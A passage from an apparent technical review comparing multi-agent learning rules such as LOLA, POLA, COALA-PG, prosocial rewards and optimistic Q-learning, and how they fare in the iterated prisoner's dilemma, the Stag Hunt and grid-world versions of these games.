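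LOLA also had trouble when a neural network stored the policy. Zhao and colleagues tested it in a donation game, varying c/b, the ratio of what a player loses by cooperating to what the partner gains, between 0 and 1. With tuned settings, LOLA always found tit-for-tat when the policy was a table of logits, but with a network it failed when c/b was high. They counted a run as finding tit-for-tat if the players earned more than 80% of the best joint payoff and each cooperated with probability below 0.65 after the other defected.

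Their remedy, proximal LOLA or POLA, limits how far a player's behaviour can change in one update, rather than how far its parameters can move. Player 1 chooses the new parameters φ that maximise

V₁(φ, θ₂′(φ)) − β D(π₁, π_φ)

where π₁ is its present policy, π_φ the new one, D a measure of how differently the two behave, and β the strength of the penalty. The partner's predicted reply, θ₂′(φ), comes from a similar calculation for player 2. Because every term depends on what the players do and not on how a program stores their policies, two programs that start with the same behaviour make the same update, provided that the best update is unique.

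Solving this exactly is usually impractical, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with repeated gradient steps. Learners using the approximation learned tit-for-tat with both tables and networks, and kept most of their success with the altered parameters. Zhao and colleagues also tested policies that remembered the whole game, at c/b of about 1/2. Over ten seeds, POLA learners almost always cooperated with each other and usually defected against a partner who always defected, while LOLA learners often learned to defect unconditionally. However, POLA usually needs many more sampled games per update than LOLA and has more settings to tune.

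The choice of parameterization also affects LOLA in the Stag Hunt. If each player uses a single logit, the shaping term is multiplied by [y(1 − y)]² relative to the ordinary gradient, and this factor is at most 1/16. A LOLA learner with logits may therefore need a much larger η to move the separatrix as far.

Another problem is that LOLA treats its partner as a plain learner even when the partner also uses LOLA. *LOQA* (2024), a paper on a later shaping rule, describes COLA (Consistent LOLA) as an attempt to fix this. According to Zhao and colleagues, COLA learns two update rules that are consistent with each other, but it remains sensitive to the choice of parameters.

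### Exploiting a partner that doesn't anticipate

When Foerster and colleagues paired a LOLA learner with a plain learner, both did better than two plain learners paired together, but the LOLA learner gained more than its partner. A rule for shaping a partner's learning is designed to raise its own player's return, and cooperation is only one way to do that.

Suppose, for example, that player 1 uses the extortionate reactive policy (5/7, 0) in the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. Its reciprocity is 5/7, so a plain learner learns to cooperate with it. Once the partner always cooperates, it earns 2 × 5/7 − 1 = 3/7 per round, and player 1 earns 2 − 5/7 = 9/7, three times as much. The partner still earns more than the zero it would get from mutual defection, so it has no incentive to return to defecting.

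Exploitation can make the choice of learning rule a dilemma. When Hutter paired LOLA with SOS in the tandem game, LOLA exploited SOS. Two SOS learners did better than two LOLA learners, but each rider would do better using LOLA, whatever rule the other used.

Hutter also studied chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each prefers that the other swerve. Each driver got 30 if both swerved and −30 if neither did. If only one swerved, that driver got 0 and the other got 40. Players could predict each other's moves. When one LOLA learner assumed a step size of 3 for its partner and the other assumed 1, the first averaged 33.0 and the second 9.8. With the approximate update and a large assumed step size, both players could end up going straight, each expecting the other to swerve.

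Chicken, like the Stag Hunt, has two equilibria in which neither player randomises. The players in Chicken disagree about which is better, but both hunters in the Stag Hunt prefer the one where they hunt stag. Shaping therefore pushes both hunters the same way in the Stag Hunts discussed here.

### Why a mixed group learns to cooperate

In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation of how self-interested shaping can produce cooperation. Their learning-aware player doesn't need the partner's parameters or learning rule. It plays a long series of games, remembers them all, and sees how the partner changes from one to the next. Naive partners update after each batch of games, but the learning-aware player updates only after the whole series.

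The main technical difficulty is giving each action the right credit. Naive learners update from a batch of B games played in parallel. An action affects the rest of its own game directly, and it slightly affects the partner's next update, which then changes all B later games. The new rule, COALA-PG, therefore multiplies the usual policy gradient factor for each action by

(1/B) × (the player's remaining payoff in this game) + (1/B) × (its payoffs in all later games across the batch)

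and adds up the results for every action in the batch. Ignoring the other parallel games gives too much weight to the present game, and the learner misses most of the benefit of shaping.

Meulemans and colleagues first tested the idea with exact gradients and five-probability policies in the iterated dilemma, with payoffs R = 1, S = −1, T = 2 and P = 0. These are the donation game payoffs used above. They report three results:

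- Against naive learners, learning-aware players developed extortionate policies, even if they started by always defecting.
- When two players that had learned to extort naive partners then trained against each other, they became cooperative.
- A group of naive and learning-aware players learned to cooperate, but a group of only learning-aware players stayed at mutual defection.

The earlier example helps explain the second result. Two players who both use (5/7, 0), the policy that extorts a naive learner, start out defecting against each other, but each reciprocates enough to make cooperating worthwhile for the other. Even plain policy gradient would take them to full cooperation.

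In a mixed group, a player trains against both naive learners and other learning-aware players. Naive learners visibly respond to incentives, so training against them moves the player from unconditional defection towards extortion. Other learning-aware players don't give in to extortion during a series of games, which moves the player from extortion towards cooperation. Without the naive learners, nobody in the group updates within a series, so a player never observes that reciprocity changes what others learn.

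This account also explains a limit of LOLA. LOLA simulates a naive partner, but its real partner is another LOLA learner, which may itself be extortionate. When LOLA anticipates only a few updates, the simulated partner stays close to the real one, so a single calculation captures both pressures. When it anticipates many, the simulated partner diverges from the real one, and only the incentive to extort remains.

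Meulemans and colleagues tested pairs of LOLA learners over 64 seeds. The pairs cooperated when they anticipated few of their partner's updates, but got low payoffs when they anticipated many. A policy trained with 20 anticipated updates successfully extorted a new naive learner, so the low payoffs came from two players trying to extort each other, not from unconditional defection. Adding the ordinary gradient back as a separate term improved the results.

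With sampled games and recurrent neural networks, COALA-PG learners again extorted naive partners and cooperated with each other, although they had to infer from a partner's play whether it was naive. Cooperation failed when the naive learners were removed. It also failed under M-FOS, an earlier shaping method that gave too much weight to the current game. These runs used only five seeds, but their results agree with the exact calculations. The evidence for the mechanism is good in the iterated dilemma, but the mechanism depends on the presence of exploitable partners.

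### What each game can establish

The published tests of these rules cover the two games very unevenly.

| Rule | Iterated dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Mostly cooperates (Foerster and colleagues, Letcher and colleagues, Qiao and colleagues) | Stag in a population starting near a coin flip (Bouteiller and colleagues); hare at a threshold of 11/12 (Qiao and colleagues) |
| SOS | Mostly cooperates (Letcher and colleagues, Qiao and colleagues) | Hare at a threshold of 11/12 (Qiao and colleagues) |
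| POLA | Mostly cooperates (Zhao and colleagues) | None in the main experiments |
| COALA-PG | Cooperates after training in a mixed group (Meulemans and colleagues) | None in the main experiments |

A rule that succeeds in the prisoner's dilemma may not succeed in the Stag Hunt, because a far-sighted player has to teach its partner something different in each game. Consider a Stag Hunt with payoffs of 5, 0, 4 and 2 and a naive partner who starts by hunting stag 20% of the time and adjusts that probability by gradient ascent with a learning rate of 0.1. If the far-sighted player always hunts stag, the partner's probability of hunting stag rises by 0.1 after each game. If the player always hunts hare, that probability falls to zero after the first game.

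| Games played | Total payoff from always hunting stag | Total payoff from always hunting hare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 10.0 | 10.4 |
| 6 | 13.5 | 12.4 |

The player benefits from hunting stag from the sixth game onward, and the partner ends up earning 5 per game as well. The player has to be patient, but it doesn't need to reciprocate and has no reason to extort. In the iterated dilemma, a player who always cooperated would teach the same partner to defect. Meulemans and colleagues' explanation, in which extortion is a step toward cooperation, therefore does not apply to the one-shot Stag Hunt.

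The inference also fails in the other direction. A rule can do well in the Stag Hunt by making its players more willing to hunt stag, even if they never learn a conditional policy. LOLA's shaping term does this. But the term is zero in the one-shot donation game, because one player's cooperation doesn't change what the other gains or loses by cooperating. It helps in the iterated version only because the players can remember and respond to each other's moves.

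## Comparing rules that change the reward, the population or the kind of update

Learners can also start cooperating without anticipating each other's updates. An experimenter can change the payoffs they learn from, the partners they meet, or the way they use payoffs to update their policies. Changing the payoffs works best in the Stag Hunt, because learners who hunt stag together keep doing so after the original payoffs are restored. A population whose members learn at different speeds can learn to cooperate in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, but varying the speeds doesn't help in a one-shot Stag Hunt.

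### Giving weight to the partner's payoff

A prosocial player learns from a mixture of the two players' payoffs:

(1 − ω) × own payoff + ω × partner's payoff

At ω = 0 the player is selfish, and at ω = 1/2 it values both players' payoffs equally. The mixture leaves R and P unchanged, because both players get the same payoff when they choose the same action. It raises the payoff for cooperating alone from S to S + ω(T − S) and lowers the payoff for defecting alone from T to T − ω(T − S).

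If we put these payoffs into the formula for the cooperation threshold, the denominator stays the same and the threshold becomes

[(P − S) − ω(T − S)] / [(R − T) + (P − S)]

Suppose each player in a Stag Hunt gets 5 if both hunt stag and 2 if both hunt hare, and that if they differ, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 4. An agent that puts weight ω on its partner's reward and 1 − ω on its own does better by hunting stag when its partner does so with probability above (2 − 4ω)/3. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, by Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer, derives the general formula and concludes that the stag basin, the set of starting policies from which both players learn to hunt stag, grows as either player's weight increases.

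If only one player is prosocial, the saddle moves to the point where each player's probability equals the other's threshold. If the players take gradient steps on their probabilities, the separatrix is the line where x + y equals the sum of the two thresholds.

| Weight ω | Threshold of a prosocial player | Starts reaching stag, one prosocial | Starts reaching stag, both prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|
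| 0 | 0.67 | 22% | 22% |
| 1/8 | 0.50 | 35% | 50% |
| 1/4 | 0.33 | 50% | 78% |
| 1/2 | 0 | 78% | 100% |

One player with a weight of 1/2 brings as many starts to mutual stag as two players with a weight of 1/4 each. The remaining 22% of starts fail because the selfish partner stops hunting stag before the prosocial player hunts it often enough. After that, a prosocial player with a weight of exactly 1/2 is indifferent between stag and hare, so its probability of hunting stag stops changing. With any larger weight, stag is strictly better for that player whatever its partner does, and all starts reach mutual stag.

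### How much weight the dilemma needs

In the one-shot dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, a prosocial player gains 5ω − 1 − y by cooperating rather than defecting, so a weight ω of at least 0.4 removes the temptation to defect against any partner.

Smaller weights can lead two learners to opposite policies. At ω = 0.3 the gain from cooperating is 0.5 − y, so cooperating raises a player's weighted reward only if the other cooperates less than half the time. The learners move apart until one always cooperates and the other always defects. The cooperator earns 0 and the defector 5, although both give the other's reward the same weight.

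The weight also lowers the degree of reciprocity, r₂, that a partner needs in the iterated dilemma. In the donation game, a learner that weights the payoffs this way gains from cooperating when

r₂ > [(1 − ω)c − ωb] / [(1 − ω)b − ωc]

For b = 2 and c = 1, the required reciprocity falls from 0.5 at ω = 0 to 0.2 at ω = 1/4 and zero at ω = 1/3. The share of random reactive partners who meet it rises from 12.5% at ω = 0 to 32% at ω = 1/4. However, ω must reach 1/2 before cooperating gives a higher reward than defecting against every partner, including those who cooperate more after a defection.

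But a learner that cooperates because its reward is prosocial has no reason to reciprocate. In the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish partner learns to defect and takes the full benefit, as Peysakhovich and Lerer warn in their conclusion. Even two prosocial players who always cooperate would start defecting if the experimenter restored their selfish rewards, because neither reciprocates. In the Stag Hunt, a selfish partner does best by hunting stag with the prosocial player, and both would keep hunting stag under selfish rewards.

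### Where one prosocial player is not enough

Peysakhovich and Lerer used policy gradient to train pairs in a Stag Hunt where R = 2 and hare always pays 1, and varied S, the payoff for hunting stag alone. Giving one player a weight of 1/2 on its partner's reward helped almost as much as giving it to both, though it did not guarantee that the pair would hunt stag.

How close one prosocial player comes to matching the effect of two should depend on S. In this game, a prosocial weight of 1/2 halves the threshold, which is (1 − S)/(2 − S) for a selfish player. If both players start out equally likely to choose stag or hare, two selfish players reach stag only if S is above 0. Making one of them prosocial extends this range to S above −1. Two prosocial players reach stag for any S, because their threshold is always below one half.

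With five players, the result depended on how they were connected. Each player chose one action to play against all its neighbours in a network. When four players were connected only to a central fifth, making the central player prosocial greatly increased the chance that the whole group hunted stag. When everyone was connected to everyone, a single prosocial player had little influence. A selfish player in that network has four neighbours, so one committed stag hunter accounts for only a quarter of its games, which is too few to make hunting stag worthwhile if its threshold is above 1/4.

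Even five prosocial players did badly in the weak-link game. Each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5, which lowers its own reward, and earns a multiple of the lowest effort in the group. Working harder helps anyone only if the player was the only one at the minimum, so caring about the others gives it little reason to raise its effort.

Peysakhovich and Lerer also built games on a five-by-five grid. In one of them, a stag chases the nearest player and hurts anyone who meets it alone. Making one player prosocial made little difference, because the player being chased usually met the stag before its partner arrived, and players learned to avoid the stag whether or not they were prosocial. Making both prosocial worked better, because each then had a reason to save the other from being hurt. In a harvesting game, where players earn more by letting plants ripen, one prosocial player did help,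 because its partner could easily discover the benefit of waiting.

### Training on random payoffs

A prosocial reward is one particular change to the payoffs. Tang and colleagues instead try many changes at random. Their method, reward randomisation, has three steps:

1. Draw N new payoff tables and train a pair of policy gradient learners on each.
2. Score every trained pair on the original payoffs and keep the best.
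3. Continue training that pair on the original payoffs, if necessary.

For any Stag Hunt, the probability of finding stag is at least 1 − 0.6^N, where N is the number of payoff tables, if the four payoffs in each table are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 and the starting policies are also drawn uniformly. With ten tables, the bound is 99.4%.

The exact figure for small gradient steps is slightly lower. In a quarter of random tables, stag is the better action whatever the partner does, and in another quarter, hare is. In another quarter, both mutual stag and mutual hare are equilibria, and by symmetry learners reach stag from half the starts on average. In the last quarter, each player does better by doing the opposite of its partner, so the two end up choosing different actions. The chance of reaching mutual stag is therefore 1/4 + 1/8, or 3/8 per table, and the chance that all N tables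 fail is 0.625^N. Tang and colleagues' proof appears to overlook the last kind of table, in which both players can start out moving towards stag without ending there. The difference is small, since at least one of ten tables still succeeds 99.1% of the time.

The success rate of training on random payoff tables does not depend on the original payoffs. When R = 4, T = 3, P = 1 and S = −100, plain policy gradient needs thousands of restarts on average to find stag, while ten random tables are almost always enough. In easier Stag Hunts, where the cooperation threshold is below about 0.57, restarting the plain learner succeeds more often per run than using random payoffs.

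Tang and colleagues also tested the method on a grid game in which two players catch a monster together or eat apples separately. The original rewards were 5 for a joint catch, 2 for an apple and −2 for meeting the monster alone. Training with altered rewards, such as 0 for an apple, produced pairs that hunted together. Further training on the original rewards made them more efficient. The final pairs scored higher than pairs trained with six other methods, including policy gradient with shared rewards.

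In the prisoner's dilemma, training on some random payoff tables would lead both players to cooperate unconditionally. That pair would score well on the original payoffs, but the third step, further training on those payoffs, would teach both to defect. Reward randomisation could find lasting cooperation in the iterated game only if training on some of the altered payoffs also taught the players to reciprocate.

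### Imagining that the last round repeats

Badjatiya, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, leave the game's payoffs alone and change the return that the learner maximises. At each round, the learner imagines that both players repeat their last moves for κ rounds before play continues as it really did. The imagined return is

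(1 − γ^κ)/(1 − γ) × last payoff + γ^κ × actual later return

where κ is a random whole number from 1 to 10. The learner adds the gradient of this return, called the status-quo loss, to its ordinary policy gradient.

The paper's explanation is that exploitation usually ends quickly in real play because the exploited player starts defecting. Imagining a long repetition makes being exploited look worse, so the exploited player retaliates sooner, and players learn to compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection.

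The update formula suggests that the extra term can push the learner towards win-stay lose-shift. The term makes the learner more likely to repeat its last move if the imagined return is above a baseline, and less likely if it is below. If the baseline is between the returns from endless mutual defection and endless mutual cooperation, the term pushes the learner to repeat cooperation after CC and defection after DC, and to switch after CD and DD.

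In the iterated dilemma with payoffs of −1, −3, 0 and −2, two learners with the status-quo loss averaged almost exactly −1.0 per round, the payoff for full cooperation, with very little variation across 20 runs. Selfish learners averaged −2.0 and LOLA learners −1.2. However, at these payoffs win-stay lose-shift is not quite a best response to itself. If the status-quo learners found that strategy, their cooperation may depend on keeping the status-quo term in the loss, as Badjatiya and colleagues did throughout.

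The Stag Hunt result is harder to interpret because the paper shows no selfish baseline for that game. Two learners with the status-quo loss earned nearly the maximum in an iterated version with payoffs of 0, −4, −1 and −3. With these payoffs, the cooperation threshold is one half, so plain gradient learners would reach stag from half of uniformly random starting points in a single-round version.

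Badjatiya and colleagues also paired their learner with fixed partners in the Coin Game, where a player can take coins of its partner's colour at the partner's expense. The learner came to defect against both a partner who always defected and one who always cooperated. Unlike a prosocial player, it is hard to exploit, but it will exploit a partner who never retaliates.

### Learners with different learning rates

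Wolfe and Plotkin kept the selfish reward and the plain gradient, and put 2,500 learners with reactive policies in a population. Each learner played the iterated donation game against everyone and followed the gradient of its average payoff. With b = 1 and c = 1/2, they compared two populations, both starting from uniformly random policies. Every learner in the first had a learning rate of 0.2, while the rates in the second were spread evenly between 0.01 and 0.39.

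The population with equal rates ended up always defecting, and its members earned almost nothing. The population with varied rates reached generous tit-for-tat, and its members earned close to 0.5 per round, nearly the most they could all earn.

At the start, every learner's gradient points towards less cooperation. For a learner at (0.5, 0.5), the slope is −0.25 in both p and q. With a learning rate of 0.39, its first update lowers each probability by almost 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.01, the update lowers each by 0.0025. The fast learners soon reach a policy close to always defect, while the slow ones have hardly moved.

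By then the slow learners are playing against defectors, which lowers q much faster than p. A slow learner that started with a high p therefore ends up close to tit-for-tat.

Eventually every learner has q at its minimum of 0.001, and the population's fate depends on the values of p. The population with equal rates has the higher average p at this point, but the population with varied rates has the higher maximum. The maximum matters more because reciprocal players have a very large effect on one another. For a player with reciprocity r, the slope for p is proportional to the average over its partners of

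(1 + s)(bs − c) / (1 − rs)²

where s is the partner's reciprocity. Two strongly reciprocal players cooperate for a long time once they start, which makes the denominator small. The table shows how many always-defect partners it takes to cancel the influence of one reciprocal partner.

| Reciprocity of both players | Always-defect partners cancelled by one reciprocal partner |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | About 3 |
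| 0.9 | About 42 |
| 0.99 | About 4,900 |

At a reciprocity of 0.99, one partner of the same kind outweighs everyone else in a population of 2,500. Such players keep raising p while the rest still defect. As more players join them, the others also begin to gain from cooperating. If everyone used either tit-for-tat or always defect, defectors would gain from reciprocating once about a third of the population used tit-for-tat.

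Wolfe and Plotkin checked this explanation by changing the learning rates after every q had reached its minimum. The population that had learned with varied rates until then still reached generous tit-for-tat when they gave everyone the same sufficiently low rate. The population that had learned with equal rates still ended at always defect when they gave it varied rates. Varied rates therefore preserve reciprocity early in learning but cannot create it later.

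Recovery was slow. It took until update 5,800 for all the learners to have p at its maximum, and at update 25,000 one learner was still exploiting the others' forgiveness. In a longer simulation, a weighted sample of 125 learners kept moving towards generous tit-for-tat over ten billion further updates.

Cooperation also became more common as the payoff ratio b/c rose, and wider variation in learning rates let populations cooperate at some lower values of b/c. With 1,000 learners, nearly all populations with the same settings had the same outcome, but with ten the results were mixed.

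Wolfe and Plotkin suggest that slow learners might help in coordination problems too, by keeping a good strategy alive until the others relearn it. Slow learners can't do this in a large population playing the one-shot Stag Hunt, because everyone faces the same average probability of stag, so everyone's gain from cooperating has the same sign. If the average starts below the threshold, all the learners move towards hare, and slow learners can only delay the fall in the average, not reverse it.

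In a large population, either everyone ends up playing stag or everyone ends up playing hare. With uniform random starts, the average initial probability of playing stag is very close to one half, so the whole population goes to hare when the threshold is 2/3 and to stag when it is 1/3. By contrast, separate pairs taking gradient steps on the probabilities reach stag 22% of the time at the 2/3 threshold.

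### Why a noisy pair still defects

Random noise can have the same effect on a population as varied learning rates. When Wolfe and Plotkin gave all learners the same rate but added noise to their updates, the population also settled near generous tit-for-tat. But almost all isolated pairs with noisy updates ended up defecting.

In a pair, if one player stops reciprocating, its partner meets nobody else who would reward it for cooperating. In a population, the few players who keep a high p, or reach one by chance, also play each other.

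The pairs also had less noise relative to their learning. While the partner defects, the gradient slowly lowers p and noise pushes it up or down at random. On average, p then stays above its minimum by roughly the variance of the noise divided by twice the downward drift per update. This is about 0.05 for the pairs, with a learning rate of 0.02 and a noise standard deviation of 0.001. For a population with a noise standard deviation of 0.01, it is about 0.5 if the learning rate was still 0.2. Many members of such a population would therefore reach a high p by chance, which a member of a noisy pair would almost never do.

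So we cannot tell from the experiment how much of the difference comes from having more partners. Wolfe and Plotkin could find out by giving the pairs as much noise as the population and running them for as long.

### Q-learners with optimistic starting values

Q-learning replaces the gradient with a table of estimates. For each state (the outcome of the previous round) and each action, the learner stores an estimate, Q, of the total discounted payoff it will earn by taking that action. It normally takes the action with the higher Q. After each round, it moves the Q for the action it took a fraction α of the way towards the sum of the payoff it received and the discount factor γ times the highest Q in the next state.

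*Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Quentin Bertrand and colleagues, proves that a Q-learner playing against itself can move from always defect to win-stay lose-shift. Both players share one Q-table, which initially favours defecting in every state, and they start in the state after mutual defection.

The proof without exploration needs starting values in a particular range. Q(DD, C) is the value of cooperating after mutual defection, and the others follow the same pattern. The conditions are

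P/(1 − γ) < Q(DD, C) < (P + γR)/(1 − γ²) < Q(CC, C) < R/(1 − γ)

together with Q(DD, D) < Q(CC, C). The first quantity is the return from defecting forever. The middle one is the return, starting with a defection, from alternating between mutual defection and mutual cooperation. The last is the return from cooperating forever. The starting values are called optimistic because cooperation looks better than endless defection before the learner has tried it.

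Bertrand and colleagues' experiments use γ = 0.6 and the payoffs R = 3.6, S = 1.8, T = 3.8 and P = 2, so the conditions become 5 < Q(DD, C) < 6.5 < Q(CC, C) < 9. The table follows one set of starting values that meets these conditions, with α = 0.1.

| Updates | Q(DD, C) | Q(DD, D) | Q(CC, C) | Q(CC, D) | What both players do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 6.60 | 7.50 | 8.50 | Defect every round |
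| 12 | 6.00 | 5.98 | 7.50 | 8.50 | Alternate between cooperating and defecting |
| 22 | 6.98 | 5.98 | 7.50 | 7.48 | Cooperate every round |
| 100 | 7.09 | 5.98 | 8.94 | 7.48 | Cooperate every round |

In the first phase, the players defect and Q(DD, D) falls towards 5, its true value. After 12 updates it drops below the untested value of cooperating, so both players try cooperation.

In the second phase, they cooperate after mutual defection but still defect after mutual cooperation, a policy Bertrand and colleagues call lose-shift. Each defection after mutual cooperation earns only 2, because the other player defects too, so Q(CC, D) falls towards 6.5 and drops below Q(CC, C) at update 22.

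In the third phase, the players cooperate after either CC or DD. Defecting still has the higher value in the table after CD and DC, since neither outcome has occurred, so the policy is win-stay lose-shift. Q(CC, C) then rises towards 9, and the players have no reason to change.

Sharing a table makes cooperation much easier to learn. Without exploration, the two players always make the same move, so neither defects against a cooperator. The learner compares only mutual cooperation with mutual defection, so S and T have no effect on what it learns. For a policy gradient learner trained against a copy of itself, the gradient still includes the gain from defecting alone, because it treats the partner's policy as fixed.

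T matters again when the players explore, because one player then sometimes defects while the other cooperates. Win-stay lose-shift remains stable only if exploration is rare and γ is above (T − R)/(R − P). This limit is only 0.125 for the payoffs in the experiments. With R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1, it is 1, so no discount factor meets the condition. The experimental game is also a milder dilemma than the one in Wolfe and Plotkin's main experiments. It is equivalent to a donation game with b = 1.8 and c = 0.2, so c/b is 1/9, compared with 1/2 in theirs.

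Bertrand and colleagues prove that, with small enough steps and little enough exploration, the learner reaches a cooperative policy with high probability. They count lose-shift as cooperative here, although two lose-shift players defect every other round. The theorem therefore does not guarantee full cooperation, though the learner did reach win-stay lose-shift in their simulations.

A neural network has no table in which to set starting values, so they first trained one against a partner that moved at random. This teaches it to defect, but leaves its values higher than they would be under endless mutual defection. For the payoffs above, the exact values after such training are 7.05 for cooperating and 7.25 for defecting in every state. These are outside the range covered by the proof, but a table that starts with them still reaches win-stay lose-shift when we apply the updates by hand. The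 networks also reached it, after about 6,000 iterations of self-play.

Bertrand and colleagues name self-play as the main limitation of their proof. They cite simulations in which separate Q-learners still cooperated most of the time, while switching between several policies.

Optimistic values should work at least as well in the Stag Hunt. A learner that shares its value table with its partner would try stag once the reward for hare fell short of its estimate, and would then learn that mutual stag gives a higher reward. Rare exploration would not undo this, because hunting hare against a stag hunter gives a lower reward than hunting stag.

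### When cooperation counts as collusion

The prisoner's dilemma also describes two competing sellers. A seller cooperates by keeping its price high and defects by undercutting the other. Mutual cooperation gives both sellers more profit at their customers' expense. Economists call this collusion, and Bertrand and colleagues note that it violates antitrust law.

In simulations, Q-learners kept prices high by punishing price cuts. A study of petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software spread after 2017, found that profit margins rose only where several competitors had adopted it.

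Economists also distinguish high prices that sellers maintain by punishing price cuts from high prices that arise because the algorithms have not learned to undercut. Q-learners without memory can reach partial cooperation, but only of the second kind, because they cannot respond to what a competitor did. An experimenter can tell which kind is present by forcing one trained player to defect once and watching the other. Under win-stay lose-shift, both players defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. We would count that response as a success in the usual dilemma experiment, but between two sellers it is the punishment that keeps prices high.

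## Whether the difference survives in larger environments and language models

In larger versions of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, ordinary learners still end up defecting, whether they are small neural networks moving around a grid or language models trained on their own payoffs. Outcomes in the Stag Hunt change more with scale. Learners can fail to reach mutual stag even when the payoffs strongly favour it, because they have to discover how to cooperate before they can learn whether it gives a higher payoff.

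### When cooperating takes many steps

In a matrix game, a player who chooses at random cooperates half the time. If cooperating means crossing a grid and meeting a partner at the right moment, random moves rarely lead to cooperation. The size of the cooperative basin then depends on exploration as well as the payoffs.

Leibo and colleagues called such games sequential social dilemmas and studied two of them. In Gathering, two players collect apples and can fire a beam at each other. Two hits remove a player for a while, which leaves all the apples to the other, so cooperating means rarely firing. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey and earn more if both are nearby when one catches it, so cooperating means hunting together.

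The learners were deep Q-networks, which use a neural network to estimate the value of each action. Larger networks defected more in Gathering but less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues argue that this is because defecting is the harder skill in Gathering, where a player has to aim at a moving rival, while cooperating is the harder skill in Wolfpack, where the wolves have to coordinate. Both games can have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, so nobody could have predicted this difference from the payoffs.

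### Estimating R, S, T and P

To find out which matrix game an environment resembles, Leibo and colleagues estimated the four payoffs from trained policies:

1. Train some players in conditions that favour cooperation and others in conditions that favour defection. In Gathering, plentiful apples led to peaceful policies and scarce apples to aggressive ones.
2. Choose a measure of behaviour, such as how often a player fires, and set cut-offs for counting a policy as cooperative or defecting.
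3. Pair the policies in the environment of interest. The average return of two cooperators is R, that of two defectors is P, and a mixed pair gives S and T.
4. Check which game's inequalities the four numbers satisfy.

Most of the social dilemmas found in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas. Wolfpack could be a prisoner's dilemma, a Stag Hunt or a game of chicken, depending on its settings. For games with more players, *SocialJax* (2025) compares the average rewards of cooperators and defectors as the number of cooperating partners changes.

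The estimates depend on the policies used to compute them. More skilful cooperators would raise R, and a table with one cooperative and one defecting policy leaves out players who reciprocate. In the table, both policies are also available from the start, but a learner may never find one of them.

### A Stag Hunt that learners fail despite favourable payoffs

*Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (Yasir, Howes and colleagues, 2024) adapts the grid-world Stag Hunt that Peysakhovich and Lerer had used for prosocial agents. Two players, a stag and two plants occupy a five-by-five grid. Players who reach the stag together get 25 each, a player who reaches it alone loses 1, and a plant is worth 2. The episode ends once both players have received a reward.

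Yasir and colleagues trained independent PPO learners five times on each of eight variants of the experiment. The players and the stag each started in either fixed or random places, and the stag either followed the nearest player or moved at random. In five variants, the players learned to hunt together much of the time. In the other three, all with a randomly moving stag, they almost always foraged.

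The next table gives the row player's estimated payoffs in those three variants. The last two columns, calculated from these payoffs, are for learners that take gradient steps on the probability of choosing the cooperative policy.

| Random elements | R | S | T | P | Cooperation threshold | Starts reaching mutual hunting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag's movement | 15.29 | 0.49 | 2.02 | 1.98 | 0.10 | 98% |
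| Stag's movement, players' start | 10.76 | 0.45 | 1.95 | 1.93 | 0.14 | 96% |
| All three | 8.38 | 0.42 | 1.96 | 1.95 | 0.19 | 93% |

Hunting is risk-dominant in all three variants by Harsanyi and Selten's definition, because the thresholds are far below one half, although Yasir and colleagues describe foraging as the risk-dominant equilibrium. If the players only had to choose between the two trained policies, they would nearly always learn to hunt.

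Two untrained players learn to forage because they rarely reach the stag together. As a rough calculation, suppose the partner wanders at random and is equally likely to be on any of the 25 cells. A player who reaches the stag then finds the partner there 4% of the time and earns 0.04 × 25 − 0.96 × 1 = 0.04 on average, while a plant earns 2. Going to the stag earns more than a plant only if the partner is there more than 3/26 of the time, or about 12%.

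A comparison in the paper supports this explanation. Yasir and colleagues also trained a single policy to control both players and maximise their combined reward, and it did badly in the same three variants. This policy had no independent partner that might fail to cooperate, so the risk of hunting alone cannot fully explain the failure.

The players did learn to hunt when Yasir and colleagues first trained them with no reward for plants and a small penalty for each step. They kept hunting together after the original rewards returned. Training twelve times as long and searching over the learning settings did not help.

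The number of random elements in the environment predicts failure poorly, although Yasir and colleagues blame the environment's complexity. Players failed when only the stag's movement was random but succeeded when its starting place was random too. To explain this, we would need to know how often untrained players catch the stag together in each variant.

### The Melting Pot versions

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a suite of more than 50 multi-agent environments that includes both games in the same format. Each game has a "Repeated" version for two players and an "Arena" version for a larger group. Players move around a map collecting two kinds of resource, then interact and receive payoffs that depend on what each has collected. The repeated prisoner's dilemma uses the familiar payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, according to *Hypothetical Minds* (2024).

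The physical skills are the same in both games, but the prisoner's dilemma requires more learning. In the Stag Hunt, a player does well by collecting mostly stag resources when its partner does. In the dilemma, a player who wants to sustain cooperation must also notice what its partner collected, remember it, and collect a different mix next time if the partner defected.

The format also changes the starting policies. If the two resources are equally common, players who collect at random start with a nearly equal chance of making either choice, rather than spread evenly over the square of possible policies. Nearly every Stag Hunt run would then end the same way, as with other starting probabilities near one half.

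A high Melting Pot score does not necessarily mean a high rate of cooperation. The main score is the average return of the trained agents when they meet unfamiliar partners. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) lists three Stag Hunt tests:

- One trained agent joins seven partners who mostly play stag. It should play stag too.
- One trained agent joins seven partners who mostly play hare. It should play hare.
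- Two trained agents join six partners who start with stag but switch to hare for the rest of the episode once anyone plays hare against them.

An agent that always played stag would do badly in the second test, so experimenters studying cooperation have to record what the agents collect as well as what they earn.

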